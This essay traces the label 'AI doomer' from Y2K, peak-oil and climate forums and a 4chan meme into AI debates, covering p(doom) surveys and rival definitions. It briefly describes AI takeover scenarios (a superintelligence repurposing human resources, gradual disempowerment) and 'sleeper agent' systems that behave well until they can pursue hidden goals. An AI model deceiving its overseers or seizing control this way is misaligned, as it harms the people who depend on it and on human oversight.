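# The "AI doomer" label: its origin, its spread in the press, and the dispute over who should be called one

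## What "AI doomer" means and why its meaning is disputed

"AI doomer" is a label for a person who thinks that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a catastrophe on that scale. It is often an insult, used mostly by people who think the fear is overblown. "Doomer" first meant someone who expected oil shortages or climate change to end civilisation. The word spread into disputes about AI in 2022 and 2023, and by 2026 government officials and company heads were using it too.

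People disagree about what someone has to believe to count as a doomer. Some apply the word to anyone who takes the danger from AI seriously, while others reserve it for people who think disaster is the likely outcome. In climate politics, "doomer" often means someone who has given up. Much of the dispute over the label comes from people switching between these meanings without noticing.

### The feared catastrophe

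The fear is mostly about future AI systems that would outperform people at nearly everything, which writers on the subject call superintelligence. In the best-known version, such a system pursues a goal its makers never intended, and humans die because it uses the things that keep them alive for something else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes two writers on this scenario. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that human beings consist of useful resources, such as "conveniently located atoms". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, similarly said that an AI could put a person's atoms to another use without hating that person.

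Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower version, which they call gradual disempowerment. Several of the systems that make up a society drift away from human control, and each drift reinforces the others. This could happen without any single rogue machine. People might survive it, at least for a while, but no longer decide much of importance.

The people who voice these fears include many who build the technology. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The preamble was more than twice as long, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted. It explained that people found it hard to speak up about the most severe risks, and that a public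 list of names would show how many others shared the worry.

The signatories came from many fields. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The heads of three leading AI companies signed too: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories were Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also mentions philosophers, pandemic scientists and nuclear scientists, and notes that no leader from Meta had signed.

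The sentence contains no probability, date or policy, which probably helped it attract signatures. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could sign it, and so could someone who puts it at 98%, and both can be called "doomers".

### Three meanings of the word

AISafety.info's explainer *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes three views that can get a person called a doomer.

The mildest view is that extinction is plausible enough to deserve attention and some sacrifice to prevent it. AISafety.info attributes this view to many AI researchers, engineers and policy analysts and to heads of AI companies, citing the 2023 statement as evidence. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks,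 but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements. It is hard to say whether those people are doomers even in the mild sense. Field had emailed 1,090 people, and those who answered may have cared more about the subject than those who didn't.

A stronger view is that extinction is highly probable. People who hold it generally expect humanity to fail to avoid the disaster but think it should try anyway. AISafety.info names Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, as holding this view. MIRI's leading figures, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, think extinction is very likely if anyone builds superhuman AI.

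"Doomer" can also mean a fatalist, someone who believes that extinction is inevitable and that trying to prevent it is pointless. This meaning is familiar from discussions of climate change, but according to AISafety.info, few people hold such a view about AI. Even Yudkowsky, who is about as pessimistic as anyone in the debate, doesn't fit this definition. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a thread in which he suggests that people would do better to ask each other what minimum policy would prevent extinction, a question a fatalist would have no reason to ask.

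Ruth, a hypothetical engineer, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% and has left a better-paid job to help lower it. She is a doomer in the mild sense, because she considers that risk serious enough to change jobs over. She isn't one in the strong sense, because she thinks humanity will probably survive. She isn't one in the fatalist sense either, because she wouldn't have changed jobs if she thought the problem was hopeless. A newspaper that calls her a doomer can defend the word as accurate, but readers who know it from climate politics will think she has given up.

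Writers use the word in different senses. Nick Lichtenberg's Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) applied it to the uproar over Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The people it cites include Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the odds of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and Hinton, who put the odds of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Someone can give figures like those without thinking disaster is likely. A few months earlier, *AI Doomer Doublethink*, by the blogger behind Internet of Bugs, had used "doomer" for people who say AI is very likely to kill everyone, a definition that would exclude Ruth.

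The word is also used more loosely. AISafety.info mentions people who apply it to the idea that AI will put artists out of work, and even to the idea that AI will never amount to much, which is nearly the opposite of the usual fear. Outside AI, a doomer can be anyone pessimistic about technology or the future in general. That broader meaning doesn't fit many so-called AI doomers, who are enthusiastic about technical progress other than AI.

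### Putting a number on it

One way to avoid the dispute would be to drop the label and ask people for their p(doom), short for "probability of doom". AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* defines this as a person's estimate of how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.

A p(doom) is a subjective probability. A figure of 20% expresses the speaker's degree of belief, not an observed frequency, and the speaker usually has no model that produces it. It works more like a bet on a match between two teams that have never met, where someone who gives one side a 20% chance should be willing to take odds of four to one against it. The number is the probability that a catastrophe happens, whether or not anyone could have prevented it, so it doesn't measure fatalism.

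Asking people for a probability can clear up some confusion about labels. According to AISafety.info, an interviewer once asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her p(doom). Khan said she was an optimist, but when the interviewer asked whether that meant zero, she replied that it was more like 15%. This self-described optimist's figure was higher than that of Ruth, whom many people online would call a doomer.

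Two people who give figures for p(doom) may have different events in mind. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who notes that people often use the term tongue in cheek, takes it to mean only human extinction. Others include futures in which everyone lives but AI is in charge. A comment under Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) gives an example of the confusion this can cause. Alice says 90%, meaning that humans will probably lose control. Bob says 5%, meaning that AI will probably not kill everyone, and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice now believes that Bob sees a 5% chance of losing control, when he puts it at 95% and accepts it. They agree that humans will probably lose control and disagree about whether that is tolerable, but the numbers they exchanged hide both facts.

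"Existential risk" is broader still, at least as Bostrom defined it. A comment under another LessWrong post, *low p x risk as the bailey for low p doom*, describes a future in which AI leaves humanity the Solar System and takes the rest of the reachable galaxies. That counts as an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, because humanity has lost most of what it might have had, yet few people would call it doom. Forecasters who want to avoid this problem have to define their terms very precisely. *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* describes a study in which a catastrophe short of extinction counted only if it began before 2100 and lasted at least a million years, with either a world economy below $1 trillion a year or a population below one million.

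Estimates of doom also cover different periods. Marcus means roughly the next hundred years. King lists people who mean five to ten years and others who mean 80 to 200. Some count only deaths that follow soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Someone who doubts that AGI will come this century could give a tiny probability of doom by 2100 but a very large probability of doom if AGI is ever built.

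A person's p(doom) also depends on what they assume other people will do. Yudkowsky's first complaint about p(doom), in the LessWrong thread, is that the figure ought to depend on people's actions. Suppose Ruth's 10% already allows for governments stepping in and for engineers like her doing their jobs. Without those efforts, her figure might be 40%. She could honestly give either number, and a reporter could print either.

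*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports predictions collected from 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Each participant who got the extinction question saw one of three versions. One asked about "future AI advances" causing extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, a second added "within the next 100 years", and the third asked about humans failing to control advanced AI and this causing such an outcome. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability above 10%, a fair-sized gap for three questions that most people would take to be the same.

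Who answers probably matters more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median of about 50% when the organisers asked them an adapted version of the first question before the event began. The researchers in the 2023 survey had given a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The paper lists four likely reasons for the difference: the audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, they were asked more than two years later, the organisers had added an "unimpeded" condition to the question, and they had offered ranges instead of a blank space. The data can't show how much each contributed.

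Lists can give different figures even for the same person. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which warns that experts often leave out the time frame and mean different things by "doom", puts Hinton at 10% to 20%. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, published a month later, puts him at 50%. Hinton has given both figures, 50% as his personal impression and 10% to 20% after allowing for the opinions of others.

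*In partial defence of p(doom)*, also on LessWrong, argues that the number is still useful as a quick way to find out which conversation to have. Someone at an AI company who answers "less than 1%" needs to hear the basic case, while someone who answers "80%" already accepts it and can discuss what to do. That seems right for answers so far apart, but the number does little to distinguish someone who answers 10% from someone who answers 20%. It also can't identify fatalists, since a person who has given up and a person who campaigns every day may both say 95%.

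A person's estimate of the risk from AI also doesn't show what policy they favor. AISafety.info points out that "doomer" tends to conflate the two, so that a high estimate sounds like a demand to ban the technology. Field asked separately when AGI should be built and offered four answers: never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible. Most of the safety researchers in the sample, the group most worried about catastrophe, chose "eventually, but not soon".

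### The groups in the argument

Many people called doomers would rather be called AI safety researchers, a term for people who work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Accelerationists want AI developed faster and with few restraints. "Accelerationist" can also be an insult, and Field cites both words as a sign that the online debate had turned tribal.

Other critics think that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI does now. Internet of Bugs, whose author identifies as a sceptic, lists disinformation, faulty facial recognition, court filings that cite invented cases, and sexual images made without the subject's consent. In its 2023 press release, the Center for AI Safety called it crucial to address harms that people already feel, but the only AI risk mentioned in the one-sentence statement people signed is extinction.

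## Where the word came from: oil forums, a 4chan cartoon and climate politics

"Doomer" comes from the Old English *dōmere*, a judge, according to legost.in's *doomer*, and a "doom" was once a law or a verdict. By the late 16th century, "doomer" could also mean someone who deals out or foretells misfortune. Merriam-Webster's *doomer* quotes a play by Robert Greene in which a character addresses Ate, the Greek goddess of ruin, as "doomer of bad-boding fates". The word stayed rare, and later writers could call people who predicted disaster "doomsayers", a term Merriam-Webster's *Doomsayer* dates to 1953.

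The present meaning developed on internet forums where people argued about whether a particular problem was about to bring down civilisation. People were already using the word in arguments about computers a few years before the arguments about oil where histories of it usually start.

### The millennium bug

Many 20th-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so it was unclear what they would do when 1999 turned into 2000. Some people expected this "Y2K" problem to be a nuisance, while others expected banks and power stations to fail. In the most extreme scenarios, millions or billions of people would die.

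Kevin Shay, who wrote a novel about the period, later compiled a *Y2K Glossary* of the slang from these discussions. He defines a doomer as someone who predicted trouble on the scale of "the end of the world as we know it". He also records the doomers' own insult for anyone who expected little harm, "polly", after Pollyanna, the relentlessly cheerful heroine of a children's book.

Shay wrote these definitions afterwards, but posts from the time confirm that people used the word. *On This Day Pre-Y2K*, Shay's collection of verbatim quotations from 1998 to 2000, includes a newsgroup message by Ken Winters from 3 January 2000, when it was becoming clear that very little had broken. Winters complained that "the doomers" had enjoyed a head start of three to five years to write books and collect alarming stories. Winters didn't explain the word, so readers of the newsgroup presumably knew it.

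These early doomers were afraid of computers, but the computers ran payrolls and power stations, and nobody thought they were intelligent.

### Peak oil

The word became much more common a few years later among people worried about "peak oil". The geologist M. King Hubbert had argued in 1956 that production of a finite resource like oil rises to a peak and then declines. By the early 2000s many people thought the world was close to the peak, and some thought civilisation would not survive the decline.

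Peak Oil Debunked's *307. Confessions of an Ex-Doomer* (2006), by a writer who signed as "Doctor Doom", describes how someone could come to believe this. Doctor Doom had assumed that about 40 years of oil were left, but fell into "a black despair" after finding Life After the Oil Crash, a website run by Matt Savinar. Savinar argued that the trouble would start as soon as production began to fall, long before the wells were empty. By then it would be too late to switch to other sources of energy, because building wind farms and nuclear plants takes energy, which would be scarce. He also argued that because modern farming depends on fossil fuels, billions of people would starve or die in wars over what was left.

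Forum members used "doomer" to sort each other. On 23 February 2005, someone on a peak-oil message board asked for a list of the best posters and suggested ranking them by outlook. An "optimist" expected no real effects, a "moderate" expected serious effects that people would survive, and a "doomer" thought it was all over for the human race. The scale measures only how bad a person thinks things will get, not whether that person has given up.

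Other members thought a doomer was by definition someone who had given up. A month later, one of them told another member who identified as a doomer, "you are a fighter, not a doomer", because nobody who thought effort was futile would write a book and hundreds of posts. Many people who worry about AI would make the same objection almost two decades later.

Doctor Doom divided doomers into two types. "Fatalists" thought there was nothing to do but wait for the end. "Powerdowners" wanted to wind industrial civilisation down to a simpler, agrarian way of life, and some seemed to look forward to it. Both thought that modern life was certain to end. Doctor Doom eventually decided that this certainty was a dogma. Savinar, for example, had rejected the alternatives to oil one at a time, when a mixture of them might be enough. Doctor Doom still thought that oil production was at or near its peak,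 but was now an "optimist" to the doomers, who used the word for anyone who doubted that collapse was inevitable.

In March 2008, Patrick White wrote about the doomers for Canada's Globe and Mail. Resilience's *Peak oil* (2008) excerpts his article at length. In the scenario White describes, oil production peaks within about a year and then plummets. Tractors stand idle, homes go cold, financial markets collapse and social chaos follows. White reported that thousands of North Americans took this seriously enough to store food, plant gardens, learn canning and recycle their own manure.

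One of them was Paul Chefurka, a civil servant in Ottawa, who identified as a doomer but kept his distance from what he called the "buy-canned-food-and-bullets crowd". He had come across peak oil online about four years before, and he said it changed his mind in about 30 seconds. At first he expected imminent catastrophe, but by 2008 he was predicting something more like a long economic downturn. He had moved from a large suburban house to a bungalow in the city, bought a smaller car, cut down on flying, and started a garden that supplied a fifth of the couple's food in the warmer months. He'd had a vasectomy, which he described as "socially responsible", and his website encouraged readers to consider not having children.

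Peak-oil believers took active steps to prepare. Salon (2006) described some who lobbied their local governments to plan for life with less oil. In John Leland's *Imagining Life Without Oil, and Being Ready* (2010), Jennifer Wilkerson, a 33-year-old designer of computer interfaces, spends three hours of a Saturday taking a phone course on how to live through the shortage. Leland notes that Wilkerson jokingly used "doomers" for herself and people who thought like her. People in this community seem to have commonly used the word with some irony.

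Some people disliked the joke. In *Collapsitarians Unite and Fall Down Together* (2010), a MetaFilter discussion of an article about the movement, a commenter called a passage about supporters who "refer to themselves as 'doomers'" deeply unfair. *The Doomer Dynamic*, an undated web page, complains that the label is for people who can't grasp a complicated position, such as the belief that civilisation is collapsing and that this is a chance for rebirth.

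More seriously, newspapers often failed to distinguish people like Savinar from geologists. *Peak Oil Theory in Canada's Globe and Mail* (Kranakis, 2014) examined the newspaper's coverage from 2000 to 2014 and found columnists and reporters writing of a "lunatic fringe", a "carbon cult" and "limits-to-growth doomsayers". White's article, headlined "Shades of Gloom: Peakniks and Doomers" in print, dismissed the science of predicting the peak as "crystal balls and crackpot formulas".

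The geologists' own forecasts were mostly less dramatic. Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, who expected conventional oil production to peak before 2010, wrote in 1998 that with enough preparation the change "need not be traumatic". Hubbert's 1956 paper ended by promising centuries of nuclear power, yet one columnist called him an "End Times prophet". Kranakis points out that the same newspaper distinguished climate scientists from climate activists, even when the scientists' forecasts were far grimmer than anything in the peak-oil literature. Kranakis is clearly sympathetic to peak-oil theory, but the comparison doesn't depend on whether the theory was right.

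By 2011 the word had spread beyond discussions of oil. That June the Canadian blogger Garth Turner used "doomers" for people who thought house prices would fall by 80%.

### The cartoon on 4chan

4chan is a message board where nearly everyone posts anonymously. Its users had long shared versions of Wojak, a simple outline drawing of a bald man with a wistful face, and by 2018 they were making a family of Wojaks with names that rhymed with "boomer", short for "baby boomer". The "30-Year-Old Boomer" was a man who was middle-aged too early. The "Zoomer" stood for the generation born around the turn of the century, and the "Coomer", who became popular in late 2019, was addicted to pornography.

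The Doomer, a 4chan cartoon character, appeared in September 2018. He is 23 and deeply depressed, drinks too much, has no hope of a career and is at high risk of opioid addiction. He wears a black beanie and a black hoodie, has dark circles under his eyes, and smokes. Kaitlyn Tiffany, who traced the meme for The Atlantic in February 2020, described him as someone who had "simply stopped trying". In Tiffany's account, such young men no longer look for friends or partners and enjoy nothing, because they know the world is ending.

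Climate change and peak oil were among the reasons the Doomer might give for thinking so, which suggests some link to the older doomers. It's hard to know how strong the link was, because someone who wanted a gloomy character whose name rhymed with "boomer" could have come up with "doomer" without having heard of Savinar. Merriam-Webster suggests that "boomer", as in "OK boomer", and "Zoomer" have probably influenced today's use of the word. Winters was complaining about doomers in January 2000, so the word's meaning is older than the memes, but the memes probably taught the word to many people who had never visited an oil forum.

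The word had a rather different meaning on 4chan. Chefurka grew vegetables and tried to persuade strangers to change how they lived, while the 4chan character did nothing and despaired as much about his own life as about the world. The new sense spread well beyond 4chan. In August 2019 Max Read asked in a headline for New York magazine's Intelligencer whether Andrew Yang, then running for US president, was "the Doomer Candidate". During the Covid-19 lockdowns, people on YouTube listened to "doomer" playlists of slowed-down post-punk, illustrated with the smoking character.

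In January 2020 the Doomer got a female counterpart, "doomer girl", with black hair, black clothes and sad eyes ringed with red makeup. 4chan users often showed her in scenes with the original character. Within weeks the meme had spread to Tumblr and other sites, where many of the people sharing it were women who adopted the character as their own. This was an early but loose case of reclaiming, since the women were taking back a drawing of a woman from men who had been making jokes with it, and probably few of them were defending a view about the end of the world. Peak-oil believers like Wilkerson had come closer to reclaiming the word itself.

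### Climate politics

People called pessimists about the environment "doomers" well before the cartoon. The writers Paul Kingsnorth and Dougald Hine founded the Dark Mountain Project, an artists' group sceptical of progress, in 2009. In 2014 the New York Times reported that critics called Kingsnorth and like-minded people "doomers" and "nihilists". But the word didn't reach a wide public until the end of the 2010s.

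The dispute over who should be called a doomer also predates the AI label. In July 2017 David Wallace-Wells published "The Uninhabitable Earth", a 7,200-word magazine article about heat waves, famine, disease, war and economic collapse. The Narwhal (2017) noted that he was describing what might happen if emissions continued on their current trend. A warning about what will happen without action is also an argument for acting, but the climate scientist Michael Mann counted Wallace-Wells's framing among the "prominent doomist narratives".

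The novelist Jonathan Franzen went further in a September 2019 New Yorker essay, "What if We Stopped Pretending?", arguing that people could no longer avert climate catastrophe and should stop telling each other that they could. Commentary on the essay brought "doomer" to many readers who had never seen the meme. The essay was also popular among people who already thought of themselves as doomers, in Facebook groups such as Near Term Human Extinction Support Group.

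Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability, had put forward a similar view in a self-published paper, *Deep Adaptation*. He saw no chance of averting a near-term breakdown of civilisation and wanted people to prepare to live through it. By March 2020 readers had downloaded the paper more than half a million times. That month Jack Hunter of the BBC called it the closest thing to a manifesto for "self-described 'climate doomers'". Like the peak-oil doomers, the people in Hunter's report were preparing for society to collapse.

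Mann called the paper "pseudo-scientific nonsense" and its "doomist framing" a new kind of "crypto-denialism". Bendell didn't deny that the climate was changing, but Mann's point was that despair leads to the same inaction as denial, and does so among people who would otherwise support cutting emissions. Someone who thinks the problem is beyond solving has no more reason to cut them than someone who thinks there is no problem.

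This argument makes a scientific claim and a psychological one, and it's possible to accept one without the other. The scientific claim is that Bendell had overstated how bad things were. Thomas Nicholas, Galen Hall and Colleen Schmidt made a detailed case for this in openDemocracy in July 2020. The psychological claim, that people who lose hope give up, seems less certain. Some do, but others plant gardens or lobby their councils, as the peak-oil believers had. Mann could fairly reply that a garden does very little for the climate.

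There may also be fewer climate doomers than the argument suggests. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?* reports a survey of 1,431 Canadians in late summer 2025, shortly after the environmentalist David Suzuki had declared the fight against climate change lost. Only 11% to 12% identified as climate doomers, meaning they believed climate action no longer mattered. Respondents guessed that the national figure was 42%.

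Other climate campaigners have been gentler than Mann. Merriam-Webster quotes Genevieve Guenther, who distinguishes despair based on a misreading of the science from the pose of people who think only they can face the truth. Guenther has no patience for the pose, but she says the most reasonable kind of doomerism comes from people who despair because the powerful seem happy to let the world burn. She thinks the answer is to get these people to call their elected officials.

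### Why Mann's charge fits AI badly

By 2020, worried people had used "doomer" as a half-joking name for themselves, and 4chan users had attached the word to a cartoon of a young man who did nothing. In climate politics, it had also become a reproach used by people who thought the problem was grave and wanted others to keep working on it. Anyone looking for a word for people worried about AI could draw on all of these meanings.

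Mann's reproach is the part that applies least well to AI doomers. It makes sense only if the doomer thinks action is pointless, and most so-called AI doomers spend their time calling for action. Merriam-Webster defines a doomer as an extreme pessimist, often one who believes that "nothing can be done". But in one of its examples, Benj Edwards of Ars Technica uses "AI doomers" for prominent people who supported a bill to regulate AI, proposed by the California legislator Scott Wiener.

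The people making the accusation are different too. Mann wanted emissions to fall and feared that Bendell would talk people out of trying to cut them. Many people who use "doomer" as an insult in arguments about AI think the danger is small or imaginary, so they have little reason to fear that despair will weaken the response to it. The nearest equivalent to Mann would be an AI safety researcher who tells a despairing colleague that hopelessness is bad for the cause.

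## How the word entered arguments about AI, 2022 to mid-2023

In April 2022 several people who worried about AI made the same complaint as Mann about a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who shared their worry. The post sounded to them like giving up, and they warned that this attitude would spread. Some of them called it "doomerism".

Their comments are the earliest uses of the word about AI that turned up on LessWrong, the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement) and blogs. There may be earlier uses, since old tweets are hard to search and nobody records what people call each other in conversation.

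### "Death With Dignity"

Yudkowsky's post "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" appeared on 1 April 2022. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, summarised it in a reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. By Ladish's account, Yudkowsky argued that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. Yudkowsky also argued that people should still do whatever most improves the "log odds" of survival, by adopting a mindset of "dying with dignity".

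*Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a text on a website for secular solstice celebrations, quotes the passage in which Yudkowsky measures dignity on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of humanity's odds of survival counts as one "bit". The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, so a 25% chance means odds of 1 to 3. A project that doubles humanity's chance of survival from about 0% earns one bit, even though the chance is still about 0%.

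By that measure, raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth about as much as raising it from 25% to 40%, although the second improvement adds 150 times as much probability. Yudkowsky assumed that the probability of success follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at the bottom. Good work there barely changes the probability but moves humanity along the curve, so someone who thinks the situation is almost hopeless still has something to work for.

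The post didn't advise anyone to stop. It described a heroic attempt to build a warning system, even one that failed for some trivial technical reason, as more dignified than nobody trying. The language wasn't new, because Yudkowsky had already talked about dying with more or less dignity in conversations that MIRI published in November 2021.

The date caused some confusion. The post ended with a question about whether it was all an April Fool's joke. According to a clarification that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, only the title and the answer to that question were jokes, and the joke in the answer was that it half pretended the rest of the post was one too. *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* expresses uncertainty about how seriously to take any of it.

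Readers' reactions to the post varied widely. One said it brought them to tears and asked for guidance on mental health. Another finally decided to try to solve alignment after realising that the experts had no idea what to do. A third put the chance of success at about 30%, far above Yudkowsky's figure, but upvoted the post because they thought people should share their beliefs openly. Ladish found the framing "demotivating and depressing".

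Some readers thought about how it would look to outsiders. One reader's brother had decided not to worry about AI at all, because he saw Yudkowsky as the field's respected alarmist and thought the whole community seemed like a cult. Readers in that position had a practical reason to want a word for Yudkowsky's outlook, so that they could say they didn't share it.

### The earliest uses found

In one much-discussed reply, a reader objected that trying to help humanity die with dignity was, emotionally, "tantamount to giving up". The reader feared it would push people towards "ineffective doomerism" and said they planned to get to work instead.

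Other commenters took up the word. One defended Yudkowsky with a story about someone who spends a lifetime building a time machine and can't admit that it isn't working, because the stakes are "too high for doomerism to be entertained". Another could imagine an "ineffective doomerism" that would be bad, but found it a relief to stop pretending that things would work out. A third was a little disappointed to see Yudkowsky "doomposting". LessWrong leaves comments open for years, so some of these may have been written after April 2022, but they read like replies to a new post.

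None of these writers explained the word, so they presumably expected other readers to know it. They could have met it in climate politics or in memes, and they used it in much the same fatalistic sense. None of them used it to divide people into doomers and everyone else.

A later LessWrong summary of the post uses the term "AI doomers". Its writer asks how someone who sees almost no hope can avoid spending all day in bed, and suggests changing one's psychology, beliefs or goals. Changing your beliefs so that you think you can make survival likely after all is "called 'hope'" and is "a popular trick among AI doomers". These doomers expect disaster but keep going, which is nearly the reverse of what the first commenters had feared.

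LessWrong users argued a lot in 2022 about how far to agree with Yudkowsky. In June he published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", and two weeks later the alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered with "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". Each post got about 900 points from readers, making them among the most popular of the year. A short name for people who mostly agreed with Yudkowsky was probably becoming useful.

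### Scott Alexander makes it a matter of degree

On 13 March 2023 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander put the word in a title. Alexander's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) begins with the usual online debate, between someone who thinks the risk of extinction is zero and someone who thinks it is any other number. Among people who are already concerned, Alexander points out, the numbers vary enormously. He gave these examples:

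| Whose estimate | Risk |
| --- | --- |
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 2% |
| Will MacAskill, philosopher | 3% |
| Median machine-learning researcher in Katja Grace's survey | 5–10% |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 10–20% |
| Average person working in AI alignment | about 30% |
| Scott Alexander | about 33% |
| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 35% |
| Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy | 50%, on a somewhat related question |
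| Eliezer Yudkowsky | above 90% |

These figures are Alexander's reports of other people's views, and they are not all estimates of the same thing. He said that Yudkowsky "seems to" be above 90%, and that his own figure changed more than he could justify. Still, the list is a useful record of opinion in early 2023, before the big public statements of that spring.

The title treats being a doomer as a matter of degree. Alexander thought it "very plausible that we die" but more likely that humanity would survive, at least for a while, so by that measure he was a doomer to some extent. But in the text he also used the word for a separate group. He apologised that his list made Yudkowsky look like the only person above 50%, explaining that he had trouble thinking of "other doomers" who were famous and had given a number in public. He also thanked "the doomers" for a way of putting the case that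 he had come to appreciate. In those passages a doomer is someone who thinks disaster more likely than not, which excludes Alexander.

Many people later set the threshold much lower. According to *varieties of doom*, whose writer sometimes gave a p(doom) of 12%, people "at some point" began to call anyone with a figure over 10% a doomer. They reasoned that anyone above 10% already had overwhelming reason to act on the risk, so a higher number would change nothing. The writer disagreed. A 10% threshold would make Alexander, Lifland and Karnofsky doomers, along with the average person working on alignment. Of the people in the table, only Yudkowsky would meet a 50% threshold.

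Alexander was more interested in the beliefs behind the numbers. He hoped that AI systems clever enough to help solve alignment would arrive before any system able to kill everyone. The pessimists replied that some of those helpful systems might be "sleeper agents", which behave well until they have a chance to act on their own goals. Which side seemed right depended partly on how single-mindedly AI systems would pursue goals and whether their abilities would grow gradually or suddenly.

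### Mockery on Twitter

Outsiders had less reason to name these people until OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI a popular subject. The earliest dated example found of an outsider using the term critically is Proof In Progress' *Doomerism Marketing is dangerous too!* (2023), a newsletter published on 9 April, four weeks after Alexander's post. It said that as the hype grew, "its critics (read: 'AI doomers')" had become louder too. The writer had seldom heard of the alignment community's leaders before then. The quotation marks around "AI doomers" suggest that the writer had picked up the phrase elsewhere.

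The newsletter also shows how loosely newcomers applied the label. It named Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru as leaders of that community, but Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on the harms that AI does now, was not an ally of Yudkowsky's. A few months later, a LessWrong commenter described her as "savagely critical" of people who predict doom.

Haldar's *AI doomers will doom us*, adapted from a video, was blunter. It opens by claiming that the AI doomers are everywhere and "want to start blowing up stuff". This refers to Yudkowsky's argument, published in Time magazine at the end of March 2023, that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce a worldwide ban on training powerful AI. Haldar attributed one man's proposal to everyone who could be called a doomer, though most of the people in Alexander's table had proposed no such thing.

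The best evidence of how the word was used on Twitter is what its users said afterwards. Much of it comes from the discussion of Ruby's *Some reasons to not say "Doomer"* (2023), a LessWrong post of 9 July. Ruby is Ruben Bloom, who helps run the site and thought the word made people think less clearly. Bloom included screenshots of hostile tweets. One Twitter user replied that the people who said "doomer" on Twitter mostly didn't believe in the danger and meant the word as an insult.

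Supporters of effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", a loose online movement, were prominent among them. A critic of the movement wrote on the EA Forum that a "smallish group" of its members strongly influenced the argument on Twitter. The critic described them as sincere in believing that "AI Doomers" were standing in the way of longer lives, prosperity and the settlement of the galaxy.

Both sides called each other names, as the doomers and pollies had over the millennium bug. The Twitter user who replied to Bloom expected the other side to shrug and say that the worried people had started it by calling their opponents "AI Risk Deniers". When asked whether anyone had really done that, the user remembered one meme that had made a critic of the worried camp very angry, but couldn't find it.

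### Shorthand in Berkeley

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said in the same discussion that the word "doomer" was common at Constellation, a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, and at Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the field. This surprised the Twitter user. Habryka said that people there often didn't mean it as a slur and seemed to be pointing at "a real cluster of views".

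Another participant used "doomer" for people who have a high p(doom), expect a fast "takeoff", and expect the most advanced systems to act as highly rational agents. In a fast takeoff, AI has little effect on the world until it is already powerful enough to be very dangerous. This person associated the views with LessWrong and MIRI, and objected to "AI pessimist" as a substitute because it covered only the high p(doom).

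The other two beliefs match questions on which Alexander had disagreed with the doomers four months earlier. That makes Habryka's claim more believable, since two insiders had separately described much the same opinions. Under this usage, a high estimate of the risk isn't enough to make someone a doomer. The term would exclude a very worried person who put the risk at 70% because they expected a slow loss of human control.

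Habryka's remark is still one person's account of how other people talked, and it doesn't show when they started. Bloom didn't dispute it, and replied that such people were part of the intended audience because they wanted a productive discussion and had picked up "doomer" as the default term. Even some people closer to the pessimists had picked it up, and one had recently admitted to Bloom that he used it. But another reader had never seen anyone on LessWrong call someone a doomer. People could evidently spend a lot of time around these arguments and see only one of the two uses, or neither.

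### Whether outsiders imposed the word

The earliest uses of "doomer" found came from readers who shared Yudkowsky's fears. Alexander's sympathetic use is the next with a firm date, and the hostile newsletter came after both. By mid-2023, AI safety researchers were using the word among themselves. This evidence counts against the description in Bloom's post of "doomer" as a label that other people applied to the group, if "other people" means those who dismiss the danger.

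People worried about AI and the people who mocked them seem most likely to have borrowed "doomer" separately from climate politics, where it had been common for more than two years by 2022. The order of the known uses doesn't prove that one group learned the word from the other, because an earlier insult on Twitter that year could easily have left no trace that anyone can now find.

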